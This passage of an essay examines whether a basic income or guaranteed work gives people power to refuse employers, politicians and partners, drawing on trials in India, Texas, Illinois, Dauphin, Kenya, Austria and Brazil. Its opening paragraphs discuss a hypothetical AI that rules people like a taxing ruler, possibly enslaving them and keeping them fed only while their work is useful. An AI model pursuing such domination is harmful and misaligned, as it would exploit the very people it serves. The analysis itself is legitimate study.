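In his other cases where government punishment is ineffective, the AI's restraint also depends on people's output. An AI with rivals takes less so that people won't flee to a rival, and an AI with no rivals leaves people enough to keep them productive, like a ruler who taxes his subjects. He accepts that such an AI might enslave people, but expects it to feed and educate them as far as that raises their output. If their work were worthless, the AI would have no reason to stop them from leaving or to keep them healthy.

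Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them but might still harm them, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. He notes that they would have more reason to pay if the harm were greater, but they would also need to have something the AI wanted.

The threat to stop working is also effective only if people can support themselves, as freed people in the Caribbean could where they had land to farm. If a city's residents stopped producing for an AI that controlled their food and payments, they would probably run out of food long before the AI ran out of materials such as zinc.

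### Support for people who don't work

The main reply to these arguments is that rich countries already support millions of people whose work they don't need. Trammell and Ho (2026) give the examples of elderly, disabled and destitute people in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, which compares ways to share the wealth from highly capable AI. They see no law of nature that would stop this support from continuing indefinitely.

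They also explain how payments might continue even if the recipients had no power. When one rich person evades tax, the other taxpayers fund the courts that make that person pay. Each keeps paying because the others would do the same to them. In principle, the owners of AI companies could enforce payment on one another in a similar way.

But wealthy people could also settle on enforcing contracts and property rights while paying nothing to anyone else. Something has to make them choose the more generous arrangement, and today voting partly does that. Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee than continued cooperation among the wealthy.

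Existing recipients also have more power than the reply suggests. Retired people vote, and most of them paid taxes for decades. If pensions stopped, their children would have to support them. Nearly all workers hope to collect a pension one day, and any of them could become disabled. A government that cut these payments would therefore anger many people whose work it still needs. If it needed nobody's work, recipients would have to rely on votes, habit and other people's sympathy.

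Votes and working relatives may be enough to keep support going. Voters have long defended pensions, and automation could make the payments far more affordable. A useful test would be how well governments treat people who can't vote and have no working relatives in the country, such as refugees barred from working. Trammell and Ho don't offer such a test. Their examples show that people can receive support without being productive themselves, but not that the support would last if hardly anyone were productive.

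### Being needed as a form of security

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* that work provides a kind of security that money alone does not. People who pay each other for work come to depend on each other, so they have a reason to look after one another. She worries that giving people money while cutting them off from the economy would make them "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants". A government that ran short of money could stop the payments. She would rather raise the minimum wage and enforce decent working conditions.

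Bryson is right that an income and a useful role protect people in different ways. A nurse whose hospital can't find a replacement has some protection even if the government is hostile, while someone who lives on a monthly payment depends on whoever sends it. But a useful role protects nurses as a group more than it protects any one nurse. Fred Mooney was one of the best workers at his mine, and the company fired him anyway because it could find another miner.

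Higher minimum wages may also do little to keep people's work in demand. They make human workers more expensive compared with software, so they could speed up automation in some jobs. A basic income doesn't have to cut anyone off from work, because people can receive it while employed.

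## The argument that a basic income lets people refuse

Many supporters of a basic income expect most people to keep working, but on better terms, because they could afford to turn down a bad job. Their argument starts with the fact that most people own too little to live on, so they have to work for somebody. They may be able to choose between employers, but they can't refuse them all, so they put up with terms they dislike. An income that arrived whether or not they worked would let them refuse those terms. Employers who needed workers would then have to offer better ones, even to people who never threatened to leave.

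### Why a choice of employers may not be enough

*Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (Widerquist, 2013) opens with a parable. A philosophy student driving home to Nevada stops at the Small Casino, where the odds favour the house. The student sees no reason to close it, because anyone who dislikes the games can stay away and use the open land around it. Twenty years later, casino owners hold all the land in the state, and nobody can eat or sleep there without working for one of them. Each owner says people are free to go elsewhere, but they can only go to another owner's land.

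Widerquist calls what these people lack "effective control self-ownership", or the power to say no. He treats it as a status people either have or don't have, like not being a slave, rather than something that grows with each extra option. In his view, people who can meet their basic needs only by working for someone else are in effect forced labourers, even if they can choose whom to work for. *Debating Basic Income* (2017) makes a similar point with Marx's idea of "double freedom": workers are free to choose which employer exploits them or to go hungry.

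One objection is that hunger forces people to work, and employers don't cause hunger. Widerquist answers that setting up and maintaining private ownership of the earth takes a great deal of force. That describes the Caribbean after 1838, when colonial governments kept freed people off idle land. It fits a modern city less well, because few residents could feed themselves even if they were given a field, and cash would be more useful to them.

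Fear of poverty can also control people who never become poor. In *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal*, Widerquist argues that a country hasn't eliminated poverty if most people still obey their bosses to avoid it.

### Where the authors differ

Van Parijs (1995), in *Real Freedom for All*, is as interested in the jobs a basic income would let people take as in the ones they could refuse. Because people would keep it on top of their earnings, they could more easily work part-time, start a business or take a low-paid job that offered training. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere (2020), in *Exit strategy or exit trap?*, quote a later essay in which Van Parijs says a basic income would mainly give vulnerable people more bargaining power rather than more purchasing power.

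Van Parijs and Widerquist disagree about how large the payment should be. Van Parijs wants the highest one that the economy can sustain, which could be above or below what people need to live on, according to the encyclopedia entry *Basic Income* (2022). He also thought that rich countries could already afford more than subsistence. Widerquist (2011), in *Why we demand an unconditional basic income*, objects that this approach doesn't adequately explain why the payment must cover basic needs and come without conditions. If basic needs cost 1,200 a month and the economy could sustain only 900, a payment of 900 would satisfy Van Parijs's principle but would not give people the power to say no in Widerquist's sense.

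The republican philosophers Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett ask whose goodwill people depend on. A worker who can leave without hardship has less to fear from a manager's ill will. In *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control*, Breen (2017) writes that both think existing regulation, a free market and a basic income that makes leaving possible would be enough to counter domination by employers. Lovett relies more on the market and would repeal some workplace regulation. Pettit would restrict firing at will, remove legal obstacles to collective bargaining and make the basic income a right that politicians can't easily withdraw.

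### An extra 900 a month

The worker in the earlier example earns 2,000 a month and has a fallback of 600, so the limit on what they will accept is 1.20. A basic income of 900 raises both figures, to 2,900 and 1,500, and the limit falls to ln(2,900/1,500), or 0.66. The worker would now refuse a demand as bad as losing half their income (0.69), which they would have accepted before.

The worker still has 1,400 to lose. An employer who only wanted money could cut pay by up to that amount, with or without the basic income, before the worker did better by leaving. But losing 1,400 hurts less with the basic income, because the worker has more left over.

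The same arithmetic supports Van Parijs's point about which jobs people would take. If the worker neither likes nor dislikes a job, their reservation wage is 600 with or without the basic income. If a job is so unpleasant that it feels like losing half their income, the basic income raises their reservation wage from 1,200 to 2,100. If they enjoy it as much as a 20 percent rise in income, their reservation wage falls from 500 to 350. So a basic income should raise the wage needed to fill unpleasant jobs and lower it for enjoyable ones.

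A benefit of 900 that goes only to people without work lowers the pressure further. The worker then has 2,000 in the job and 1,500 outside it, so the limit is 0.29, and an employer could extract only 500 in cash. The government also pays far fewer people. But officials have to decide who qualifies, and Birnbaum and De Wispelaere point out that people who resign often put their unemployment insurance at risk. For a worker who is certain to lose the benefit by resigning, the limit is 1.20 again. For a worker who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that officials will refuse the benefit, it is 0.65, about the same as with the basic income.

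Whoever judges eligibility for a benefit also gains leverage. If an official could cut the income of a person without work from 1,500 to 600 by stopping the benefit, that person would accept demands of up to 0.92 to keep it. A government that could stop a basic income would have the same leverage over that person, though it wouldn't need officials to examine each case.

Taxes could remove much of the difference between the two payments. If the government took back the whole 900 in tax from people earning 2,000, they would again have 2,000 in work and 1,500 out of it. The limit would be 0.29, as with the means-tested benefit. The tax office would still need to know what people earned, but nobody would have to judge why they had left a job or whether they were trying hard enough to find another.

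### Level, duration and certainty

In the formula, even a small payment helps. A basic income of 300 lowers the limit from 1.20 to 0.94, and adding another 600 lowers it by only about the same amount again. In real decisions, a payment may have to reach a certain size before it helps. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere give the example of a single mother who lives with her parents and relies on them for free childcare. A basic income may not help her take a better job in another town until it is enough to pay for childcare there.

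Better-paid workers would need a larger payment to become equally independent. For someone who earns 5,000 and has the same fallback of 600, a basic income of 900 lowers the limit from 2.12 to 1.37, which is still higher than the limit for the worker on 2,000 with no basic income. In *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?*, Drugge (2025) argues that many republicans wrongly assume that people become independent of their employers once they no longer risk poverty. People judge a loss by what they had before, and those with middle-class salaries have middle-class rents and mortgages to pay. Savings, or confidence about finding another job, would make them less vulnerable.

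This matters most if a basic income replaces unemployment insurance. According to Drugge, a single person in Denmark who had earned two-thirds of the average wage could expect about 78 percent of their previous net income after losing a job in 2022, compared with an OECD average of 65 percent. At 65 percent, the worker on 2,000 would fall to 1,300, and the limit would be 0.43. If the government abolished the insurance and paid everyone 900 instead, the worker would have 2,900 with the job and 900 without it, and the limit would rise to 1.17. Even if taxes took back the whole 900 while they worked, the limit would be 0.80. The change would make insured workers easier to pressure, but it would help gig workers and others who can't get the insurance.

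How long the money lasts also matters. Suppose the benefit for people without work stops after six months, and the worker expects to need a year to find another job. The average limit over that year is 0.75, slightly worse than the 0.66 with a basic income that continues all year.

Another advantage of a basic income is that people already receive it when they are thinking about resigning, so they don't have to guess whether an application will succeed or how many weeks it will take. Drugge argues that this certainty makes leaving a job less frightening than the size of the payment alone would suggest. But few people would rely on a basic income to resign if they expected the next government to abolish it.

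### How exit could become a trap

Birnbaum and De Wispelaere doubt that a realistic basic income would give the most vulnerable workers much bargaining power. Workers can credibly threaten to leave only if they have the legal right to quit and a reasonable chance of finding a comparable or better job. They usually also need some money to live on in between, which is the only one of these conditions that a basic income meets.

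Leaving a job can also harm people in ways that a modest payment wouldn't make up for. Some would lose pension rights or insurance that came with the job. A gap in employment or a bad reference can damage someone's prospects for years. Many low-paid workers depend on relatives and neighbours for childcare, so they can't easily move to where the better jobs are. People who leave may also miss their colleagues and feel ashamed of being unemployed. Employers know this, and may not believe a worker who threatens to resign.

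If workers' threat to quit is empty, a basic income leaves them roughly where they were. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere argue that it could even leave them worse off, in what they call an exit trap. To pay for it, a government might cut other support that people need in order to leave a job. Employers might offer more part-time, temporary and low-paid work, since everyone would have another income. Van Parijs himself suggested in 1992 that unions could accept more flexible work in exchange for a basic income, which would also weaken the case for minimum wages. If workers came to rely on being able to quit, they might put less effort into unions, which helped win many of their current social rights.

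The risk they describe is greatest where many people compete for few jobs. A worker who resigns may not find another job, while the employer quickly replaces them. A payment meant to support the worker between jobs then becomes all they have to live on.

Governments and unions could avoid some of these problems, for example by keeping the minimum wage and existing benefits. A shortage of jobs is harder to fix, but it doesn't by itself make a basic income harmful. Someone who can't find work is still better off with 1,500 a month than with 600. The payment leaves people worse off if they resign because they overestimate what it will do for them, or if it makes them lose a job they wanted to keep. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere think such job losses could happen, because mass layoffs might seem more acceptable if everyone had an income.

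Birnbaum and De Wispelaere also accept that people who leave the labour market altogether can help those who stay. Wages rose in a Canadian town during a guaranteed-income experiment in the 1970s, and they attribute this mainly to some residents working less, not to workers threatening to quit. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright thought that employers who feared labour shortages might become more willing to deal with unions. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere argue that for this to happen on a large scale, the payment would have to support a respectable standard of living, and people would need ways to earn respect outside paid work. An empirical study, *Basic Income, Labour Power, and the Exit Option*, found that a basic income can strengthen workers and support collective organisation, but expresses doubt that it could transform labour relations on its own.

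### Whether workers need a basic income

Jubb (2008), in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power*, asks whether a basic income is necessary or sufficient for freedom from domination. He argues that people in a market are free from domination if they can leave it or have effective market power. For example, a nurse whom five hospitals want to hire can refuse an unreasonable demand from one of them without a basic income.

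A basic income may not be enough for the people who do need one. Jubb argues that people who can't protect themselves in the labour market without help may be vulnerable in other parts of life as well, whether or not they have a basic income. For example, a kitchen porter who can now afford to quit may still struggle to get a landlord or a doctor to take him seriously. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a basic income, though it doesn't justify withholding one.

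### Authority that comes with the job

Other critics argue that being able to leave a job does little for people while they stay in it. An employment contract can't list every task in advance, and the law generally lets the employer fill in the gaps. A shop assistant might resign over a pay cut, but is unlikely to resign over an order to restack a shelf needlessly. The manager can therefore win hundreds of small disputes, which together determine what the working day is like.

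If every employer has this authority, workers who change jobs are still subject to it under their new employer. Breen describes a group of "workplace republicans" who challenge Pettit and Lovett's approach and defend giving employees a voice and some control in their workplaces. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers even if a basic income lets them leave employment altogether.

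However, a shop assistant who wouldn't resign over one small order about a shelf may well resign after a year of them, and a manager who knows this has a reason to hold back. The threat of resigning is weaker when people love their work, because a basic income can't give a teacher who quits another class to teach.

### Mitigating, reducing and eliminating domination

White (2021), in *Freedom, Exit and Basic Income*, accepts that supporters have exaggerated what a basic income would do, but defends a more careful version of the republican argument. In his terms, a basic income mitigates domination if managers keep their power but become more careful about using it, reduces it if they have less power, and eliminates it if they have none. He also distinguishes between a basic income helping to achieve one of these results, being necessary for it and being sufficient for it.

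The authority that comes with an employment contract is a strong reason to think a basic income isn't enough to eliminate domination at work, though it could still reduce it. In the example, the limit drops substantially, from 1.20 to 0.66, but the worker remains under considerable pressure. Pettit holds that any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom somewhat, which implies that a partial reduction is worth having. A small payment is harder to defend on Widerquist's view, because he thinks people either have the power to say no or don't.

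According to Drugge, White also argues that governments can reduce some of the costs of leaving a job. They can provide health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job, and change pension rules so that a short period of unemployment does little damage. The shame of being unemployed would be harder to remove. White adds that a basic income may protect people from domination in the family and by welfare officials, so its effect at work is only part of the case for it.

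This reply succeeds, but it leaves supporters with a fairly modest claim. Better unemployment insurance, stronger unions or a ban on unfair dismissal would also help reduce domination. To justify a basic income on these grounds, supporters would need to show that it reduces domination more than the same money and political effort would elsewhere.

### If an employer can use a machine instead

People who refuse a job can force an employer to respond only if the employer needs someone to do the work. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere warn that companies might automate unattractive jobs instead of paying more for them, and AI makes that easier.

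A basic income raised the reservation wage for the unpleasant job from 1,200 to 2,100. If the worker produces 3,400 a month, the most the firm can keep after paying the wage falls from 2,200 to 1,300. If an AI system would leave the firm with 1,500, the firm would have hired a person before the basic income but will now buy the system.

Refusing the job has not improved it, but the basic income has still protected the person, who has 1,500 a month without working. Without a basic income, doing this job for 2,000 a month would have been worth only as much to them as receiving 1,000 a month without working.

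In the bargaining model from the section on jobs, a basic income wouldn't change the wage, because workers would receive it whether or not they reached an agreement. In the case where AI also worsened the worker's alternatives, a basic income of 900 would leave the wage at 1,400 but lower the limit from 1.25 to 0.57. A benefit of 900 paid only to people without work would raise wages, but it would also lead firms to replace workers sooner. With the original fallback of 600, the firm would automate once the AI system left it with 1,900 a month, instead of 2,800.

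Van Parijs's argument about bargaining power therefore weakens as employers find substitutes for people. Widerquist's argument holds up better, because he values being able to refuse whether or not anyone improves the offer, but it would require a larger payment if jobs became scarce. Suppose the worker's original fallback of 600 came from odd jobs, and AI took those over too. If the worker still had a job paying 2,000, they would have only the basic income of 900 to fall back on, and the limit would be 1.17, almost as high as before the basic income.

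## What income and job guarantees did to workers' bargaining with employers

If a secure income lets people refuse bad terms, employers who need workers should have to offer better ones. Researchers have looked for this effect in Indian and Kenyan villages, two American states, a small Canadian town and across Austria. Guaranteed work in India produced the clearest gains. The results for cash payments are weaker and harder to interpret.

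### What would count as evidence

The most direct sign that a guarantee strengthened workers' bargaining position would be a higher reservation wage, the lowest wage they would accept. But researchers usually measure this by asking people, and their answers may not match what they would accept when rent is due.

Higher pay from the same employer would be better evidence of bargaining power than higher average pay, which can go up without anyone getting a raise. If three people earn 10, 14 and 18 an hour and the lowest-paid one quits, the average for those still working rises from 14 to 16. Better conditions, such as predictable shifts or fewer unsafe tasks, would also be evidence, as would more people leaving bad jobs, especially for better ones.

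Working fewer hours is not by itself a sign of bargaining power. A cleaner who drops a shift to spend the evening at home may be happier, but her employer hasn't conceded anything, and a manager who bullied her can still do so when she works. Shorter hours affect bargaining only if so many people cut back that employers run short of staff.

### A more dependable job guarantee in India

In Andhra Pradesh, the biometric payment cards described earlier made India's rural employment guarantee more dependable without increasing its official benefits. Labourers therefore had a better fallback if they turned down a landowner's offer.

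The state introduced the cards in a random order across 157 sub-districts. This let Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar compare whole local labour markets in *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs* (2023), whereas most studies compare individuals. The earnings of households that used the programme rose by 14 percent, and poverty fell by 26 percent. The researchers found that 86 percent of the income gains came from outside the programme, because private employers paid higher real wages and hired more people.

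Workers' reservation wages, the lowest pay they would accept, also rose. This would be expected if the programme made workers more willing to refuse low pay, but it doesn't prove that it did. Workers can also hold out for more when they know that other farms have started paying more.

Landowners' returns from their land fell, which helps rule out higher farm productivity as the reason wages rose. If farms had become more productive, landowners should have shared in the gains.

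### Why wages and jobs rose together

Employers hired more people when labour became more expensive, although they would normally hire fewer. Employment grew most in villages where a few people owned much of the land. Muralidharan and colleagues take this as a sign of monopsony.

Suppose, for example, that a landowner is the only employer in a village, and each labourer adds 200 rupees a day to his income before wages. He pays everyone the same daily rate and has to raise it to attract more people. A rate of 20 rupees gets him one labourer, 40 gets him two, and so on. Five labourers cost him 100 each, or 500 in total. A sixth would raise the rate to 120 and the total to 720. That is 220 more for someone who adds only 200, so he stops at five and keeps 500 a day.

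Now the government offers dependable work at 140 a day. Nobody will work for the landowner for less, so he no longer saves anything by keeping his workforce small. Each labourer costs 140 and adds 200, so he hires all seven who are willing to work at that rate. Wages and employment both rise, and his profit falls from 500 to 420.

If several landowners had been competing hard for labourers, the wage would already have been close to 200. The government's offer of 140 would then have had no effect, and an offer above 200 would have reduced employment. Instead, employment grew most in villages where landownership was concentrated and labourers had the fewest employers to choose from, which suggests that weak competition had kept wages down.

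Landowners seem to have expected something like this. They vehemently opposed the programme when it began, according to Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings*. Caribbean planters had similar reasons for keeping freed people off spare land.

The evidence for monopsony isn't conclusive. The state randomised the cards but not land ownership, and villages with a few big landowners may differ from others in other ways that affect jobs. Businesses outside farming also grew quickly, even though they had to pay higher wages, probably because people had more money to spend locally, so some of the new jobs came from extra demand. But extra demand alone would not easily explain why landowners ended up worse off.

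Like the firm in the previous section, the landowner in the example gives in only if no machine would leave him with more than 420 a day.

### Why guaranteed work differs from cash

Labourers can't work at a government worksite and on a landowner's farm on the same day, so refusing the landowner's offer lets them earn money they would lose by accepting it. A basic income is paid whether they accept or refuse. As the previous section explained, it makes refusing less painful, but in the simple bargaining model it doesn't change the wage.

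The programme also makes labour scarcer for private employers, because people are unavailable to them on the days they work for it, whereas people who receive cash may go on working as before. The public wage also gives everyone in the village a figure to compare with the landowner's offer.

Guaranteed work has its own weaknesses as a source of independence. Someone who is ill or looking after a baby may not be able to dig a ditch, but could still receive cash. The work also has to be available, and Sukhtankar, one of the researchers behind the card study, calls "guarantee" a misnomer in a separate review of the programme because officials ration the work. He finds that the programme seems to have raised private wages in rural India more generally, but that older children did worse in their education.

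The Indian results are therefore good evidence that a better fallback can raise wages, at least where few employers compete for workers and the fallback is another job. They don't show that a monthly payment would also raise wages.

### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed test of cash comes from the United States. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports on a trial by OpenResearch, an American research organisation. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month with no conditions. A lottery placed people in this group or in a comparison group of 2,000 people who received $50 a month.

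Participants were 21 to 40 years old at recruitment. Their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by around 40 percent. At least 96 percent of participants answered each of the two main surveys, and the researchers could check many of the answers against earnings that employers report to the state. Pathways to Work, a US government evidence clearinghouse, rates the study's design "high."

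Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,800 a year lower. Most of the reduction in work came from people leaving their main job, and few dropped a second one. Recipients spent the extra time mostly on leisure.

Some of the results suggest that recipients were holding out for better jobs. Their average spell without work was 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's 7.8 months. They were more likely to be looking for a job but applied for slightly fewer. But they didn't apply for noticeably different kinds of jobs.

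Recipients' jobs were no better either. Vivalt and colleagues used 35 measures of job quality, including pay, benefits, stability, discrimination and fair treatment by the boss, and can rule out even a small overall improvement. Their best estimate is that recipients' pay was 11 cents an hour lower, and they can rule out a gain of more than 60 cents. For someone working 40 hours a week, 60 cents an hour is about $100 a month, or a tenth of the payment.

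The simple bargaining model predicts no pay rise, so it is not so surprising that pay didn't go up. Working conditions didn't improve either, which is more of a problem for supporters of guaranteed income. Someone who gets $1,000 a month regardless should be less willing to put up with a boss who cancels shifts at the last minute. The researchers could measure job quality only for people who had jobs, so the average should have risen a little if recipients had mostly quit the worst ones, but it did not.

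Supporters often point out that hours fell only slightly. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, says this challenges the claim that unconditional payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. That is fair, but the small fall isn't evidence that employers treated anyone better. Widerquist, who values the power to refuse for its own sake, may care more that some recipients could afford to leave their jobs.

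### What a small trial can miss

A trial like this might not detect bargaining power even if a permanent basic income would create it. One reason is that employers don't know which workers are getting the money and could afford to leave, so they have no incentive to treat them more carefully. The 1,000 recipients lived in 19 counties, including the ones that contain Dallas and Chicago, so few managers can have employed more than one or two.

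A trial of a thousand people is also too small to make labour scarce. If a warehouse worker in the trial quits, the company can hire one of the many neighbours who don't receive the payment. If everyone in the city received it and 4 in 100 workers left their jobs, warehouses across the city would need replacements at the same time.

Wages might then rise for people in general, including the comparison group, so a study that compared recipients with their neighbours would find no difference. Ideas for India warns that researchers who measure only a policy's direct effects may greatly underestimate its impact. In Andhra Pradesh, counting only the money from the programme would have missed 86 percent of the gain.

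The payments were also temporary, and people who know they will soon need a job are not in a strong position to bargain. It would be risky to give up a steady job or fall out with an employer because of a payment that stops in three years. The American recipients did more to look for work in the final year, and the gap in employment seemed to narrow.

Researchers also measure how much people work more often than how their employers treat them. In a review of American guaranteed-income pilots, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) concentrate on the share of participants with jobs. That share is important for estimating what a programme would cost, but it doesn't measure whether the terms of those jobs got better or worse.

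These limits explain the lack of pay rises from existing employers better than they explain the rest of the American results. People looking for a new job only need enough money to wait for a good offer, whether or not the employer knows about the payment. The recipients did wait a little longer, but they ended up in similar jobs.

Small trials can miss harmful effects as well. If companies knew that every applicant had another $1,000 a month, some might offer lower pay.

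### Mincome and the employers of Dauphin

One way around these problems is to offer the money to a whole town. In the 1970s the governments of Canada and Manitoba did this in Dauphin, Manitoba, as part of a three-year experiment called Mincome. It guaranteed a family of four an income equivalent to 18,725 Canadian dollars, according to Wright and Calnitsky. Employers in Dauphin could assume that anyone they hired was eligible.

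In *The employer response to the guaranteed annual income*, Calnitsky (2020) sets out two opposite predictions about wages. One is that the guarantee acts as a subsidy to employers, who can pay less because the government makes up the difference. The other is that it gives people an alternative to work, so employers have to raise wages to find staff. Wages in Dauphin rose (see the previous section), which favours the second prediction.

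A shortage of workers probably explains most of the rise, as Birnbaum and De Wispelaere argue. Labour force participation in the town fell by 11 percentage points. Calnitsky and Latner found that people who explained why they had stopped working typically mentioned care work, illness or disability, uneven job opportunities, or education. By leaving work, they may have strengthened their neighbours' bargaining position without having any dispute with an employer.

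Mincome also probably raised wages more than a basic income would have, because the payment shrank as a family's earnings grew. People gave up some of it by taking a job, so, like a benefit for people without work, it raised their income without a job more than their income with one. Dauphin is only one town, and anything else that affected its employers in those three years could have affected wages too.

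### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

The trial in rural Kenya comes closer to a permanent basic income. GiveDirectly, a charity, promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough for the most basic needs. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared these villages with 100 that got nothing, 80 that got the same payments for only two years, and 71 where each adult received about $500 at the start. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of the charity. The team surveyed people in late 2019 and early 2020, by which time adults in all three groups of paid villages had received similar amounts.

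People in the 12-year villages worked about as much in total as people elsewhere, but they spent fewer hours working for others, mainly on farms, and more in their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25 percent. Leaving an employer to run a shop is a form of exit. The single payment of $500 had similar effects, though, so having the money to stock a shop may have mattered as much as knowing that an income would continue.

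Village elders in the 12-year villages also reported wages about 19 percent higher for farm labour and 40 percent higher for construction than in the villages without payments. These figures are weak evidence of a large gain in bargaining power, because they are the wages of labourers who came from outside the village, many of whom would not have been getting the payments. When villagers were asked the lowest wage they would accept on a public works project, their answers were only about 3 percent higher. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that wages rose mainly because employers wanted more labour.

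The trial's results hint that it matters how long payments last. People who were getting them for only two years asked for wages less than 1 percent higher than people in the unpaid villages did, a difference that could easily be chance. The promise of ten more years of payments may have given others the confidence to hold out for higher wages. But people who had received a single payment, with no more to come, also asked for about 2 percent more in the main farming season.

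Another result does not fit the bargaining account well. People in the 12-year villages were less depressed than people in the unpaid villages, but they also felt less in control of their lives, which Banerjee and colleagues find puzzling. If a secure income makes people readier to stand up to an employer, one would expect it to make them feel more in control.

### Austria's unemployment benefits

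The Kenyan payments may have been too small to affect wages much through bargaining, or the American ones too brief. The Austrian evidence is harder to explain away. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) examined what happened to the wages of people with jobs when four large reforms changed how much Austria paid people who were out of work.

Unemployment benefit should be a better test of the theory than a basic income, because people receive it only if they don't have a job. Raising it therefore improves only the fallback. In the bargaining formula used earlier, with an equal split, another 100 a month in the fallback raises the wage by 50. The standard models that Jäger and colleagues tested predict a rise of 24 to 48 for the same increase. They found a rise of less than 1 and can rule out anything above 3.

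The result was much the same for low-paid workers and for people likely to be unemployed for a long time if they lost their jobs, whose bargaining position should depend most on the benefit. Wages were just as unresponsive among people who had recently been unemployed. Unlike workers who resign, who can't count on getting the benefit, many of them could presumably have compared a job offer with staying on it.

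The usual excuses for small pilots don't help much here either. These were large public reforms, and employers could easily find out about them.

Jäger and colleagues conclude that something shields wages from changes in what people would have without a job. For example, an employer might follow a fixed pay scale or match what other firms pay. If a worker who leaves is likely to go straight to another firm, the employer has to consider that firm's offer but can mostly ignore the level of unemployment benefit. In *Basic Income and the Labour Market*, Green (2023) asks whether a basic income would give workers the backing to demand higher wages and better conditions. He focuses largely on how economists could improve their models of the labour market, which the Austrian result suggests they need to do.

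The Austrian and Indian results may still be compatible. Labourers in Andhra Pradesh could work for the government instead, so a landowner who offered too little would have been short of workers. Higher unemployment benefit doesn't create a competing employer. If this explains the difference, a basic income would raise wages mainly by drawing people out of the labour market, as seems to have happened in Dauphin, or by increasing demand for their work, as in Kenya. Giving each worker a more comfortable fallback would do little by itself to raise pay.

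But leverage affects more than pay. On the scale from the first section, raising a worker's fallback from 600 to 900 while the wage stays at 2,000 lowers the limit from 1.20 to 0.80. A driver in that position might now refuse to take out a van with bad brakes, and wage data would not show the refusal. The American researchers asked about treatment at work and found no improvement, but the recipients' managers could not know who could afford to leave.

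A better test would pay everyone in a labour market for many years and measure what employers demanded of workers as well as what they paid them. The Kenyan trial covers whole villages and commits to paying for many years. But nearly three-quarters of its households ran their own farms before the payments began, so many participants already had less reason to fear a boss than an American warehouse worker does.

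## What greater security did to dependence on politicians and partners

A better fallback could also help people refuse a politician who trades favours for votes, or a partner who controls the household's money. Tests of both effects are in some ways more revealing than wage data, because they measure whether people stopped asking for favours, changed their vote or suffered less violence.

### Water and favours in northeast Brazil

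In 2012 the dry interior of northeast Brazil was in its worst drought for fifty years. Many rural families there have no piped water, and when the water runs out or someone falls ill, they often ask a local politician for help. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of such families, in which 21 percent of adults had asked a candidate for a private favour during the 2012 election year. About a third of the requests were for health care and a quarter were for water. Politicians granted roughly half of all requests.

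The arrangement works like insurance: people give politicians their votes in return for favours when they need them. Brazil's electronic voting is secret, so politicians can't check how people voted, and many families show their loyalty in public instead. Nearly half of those surveyed had worn a candidate's sticker or shirt, put a flag or banner on their house, or displayed their support at a rally. This is risky, because a winner may refuse to help people who openly backed the loser. People were more likely to declare their support where the rains had failed.

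The researchers worked with ASA, a Brazilian charity network, to see what would happen if families needed less help. ASA began building water tanks beside people's homes in January 2012. The study covered 1,308 households in 425 neighbourhoods, and a lottery decided which neighbourhoods would get tanks. Each tank collects rain from the roof, holds 16,000 litres and costs about $1,000. ASA gave the tanks away, and local politicians had no say in who received one.

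A full tank would last a household of four 200 days if each person used 20 litres a day. The household also owns the tank, so a mayor can't take it away as he might stop a payment or end a job. In the driest places, people filled their tanks partly from water trucks, so they still depended on whoever sent the trucks. But a family with several months of water at home has time to look for another supplier.

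In the comparison neighbourhoods, 17.7 percent of people asked a politician for a private favour in a given year. The tanks reduced that share by 3.0 percentage points, or 17 percent. Requests for things other than water fell too, and the effect was just as large in 2013, when there was no local election. People didn't significantly change how often they asked relatives, friends or community groups for help.

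Bobonis and colleagues also looked separately at people who had talked to a local politician at least once a month before the campaign, who were the most likely to be trading votes for favours. Their requests fell by 10.9 points, or 38 percent. Requests from everyone else did not clearly change.

### Counting votes by machine

People may not tell an interviewer truthfully how they voted, so the researchers used official results. Brazil assigns each voter to a voting machine and publishes the vote count for each machine. The researchers asked participants for their machine number to count how many used each machine and how many of those lived in neighbourhoods chosen for tanks.

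They then compared voting machines in the same polling place. Suppose two machines in a school each serve ten people from the study. On one, seven of the ten are from neighbourhoods chosen for tanks, and on the other, three are. The lottery created that difference, so if mayors tend to do worse on machines with more voters from the chosen neighbourhoods, the tanks are probably the reason.

The researchers did this for 909 machines in the 21 municipalities where the mayor sought re-election. They estimate that being in the tank group made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for the mayor. Challengers gained about as many votes as mayors lost, and turnout didn't change.

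The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. In the school example, the estimate implies a difference of 0.4 votes between machines that each record about 260 votes for mayor. The result is only just statistically significant. When the researchers added 18 municipalities where the mayor's group had put up a different candidate, the estimate fell to 7.6 points and narrowly lost significance. By the end of 2012, only 67.5 percent of households in the tank group had a tank, while 20.2 percent of the comparison group had got one elsewhere. If only people with a tank changed their vote, each would have become about 21 points less likely to support the mayor, which seems a lot.

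The likely explanation is that families in the tank group needed the mayor less. The researchers found little support for other explanations. These families didn't think the mayor was any less honest or competent, and candidates visited them and offered them handouts as often as they did other families.

### Drought and a replication

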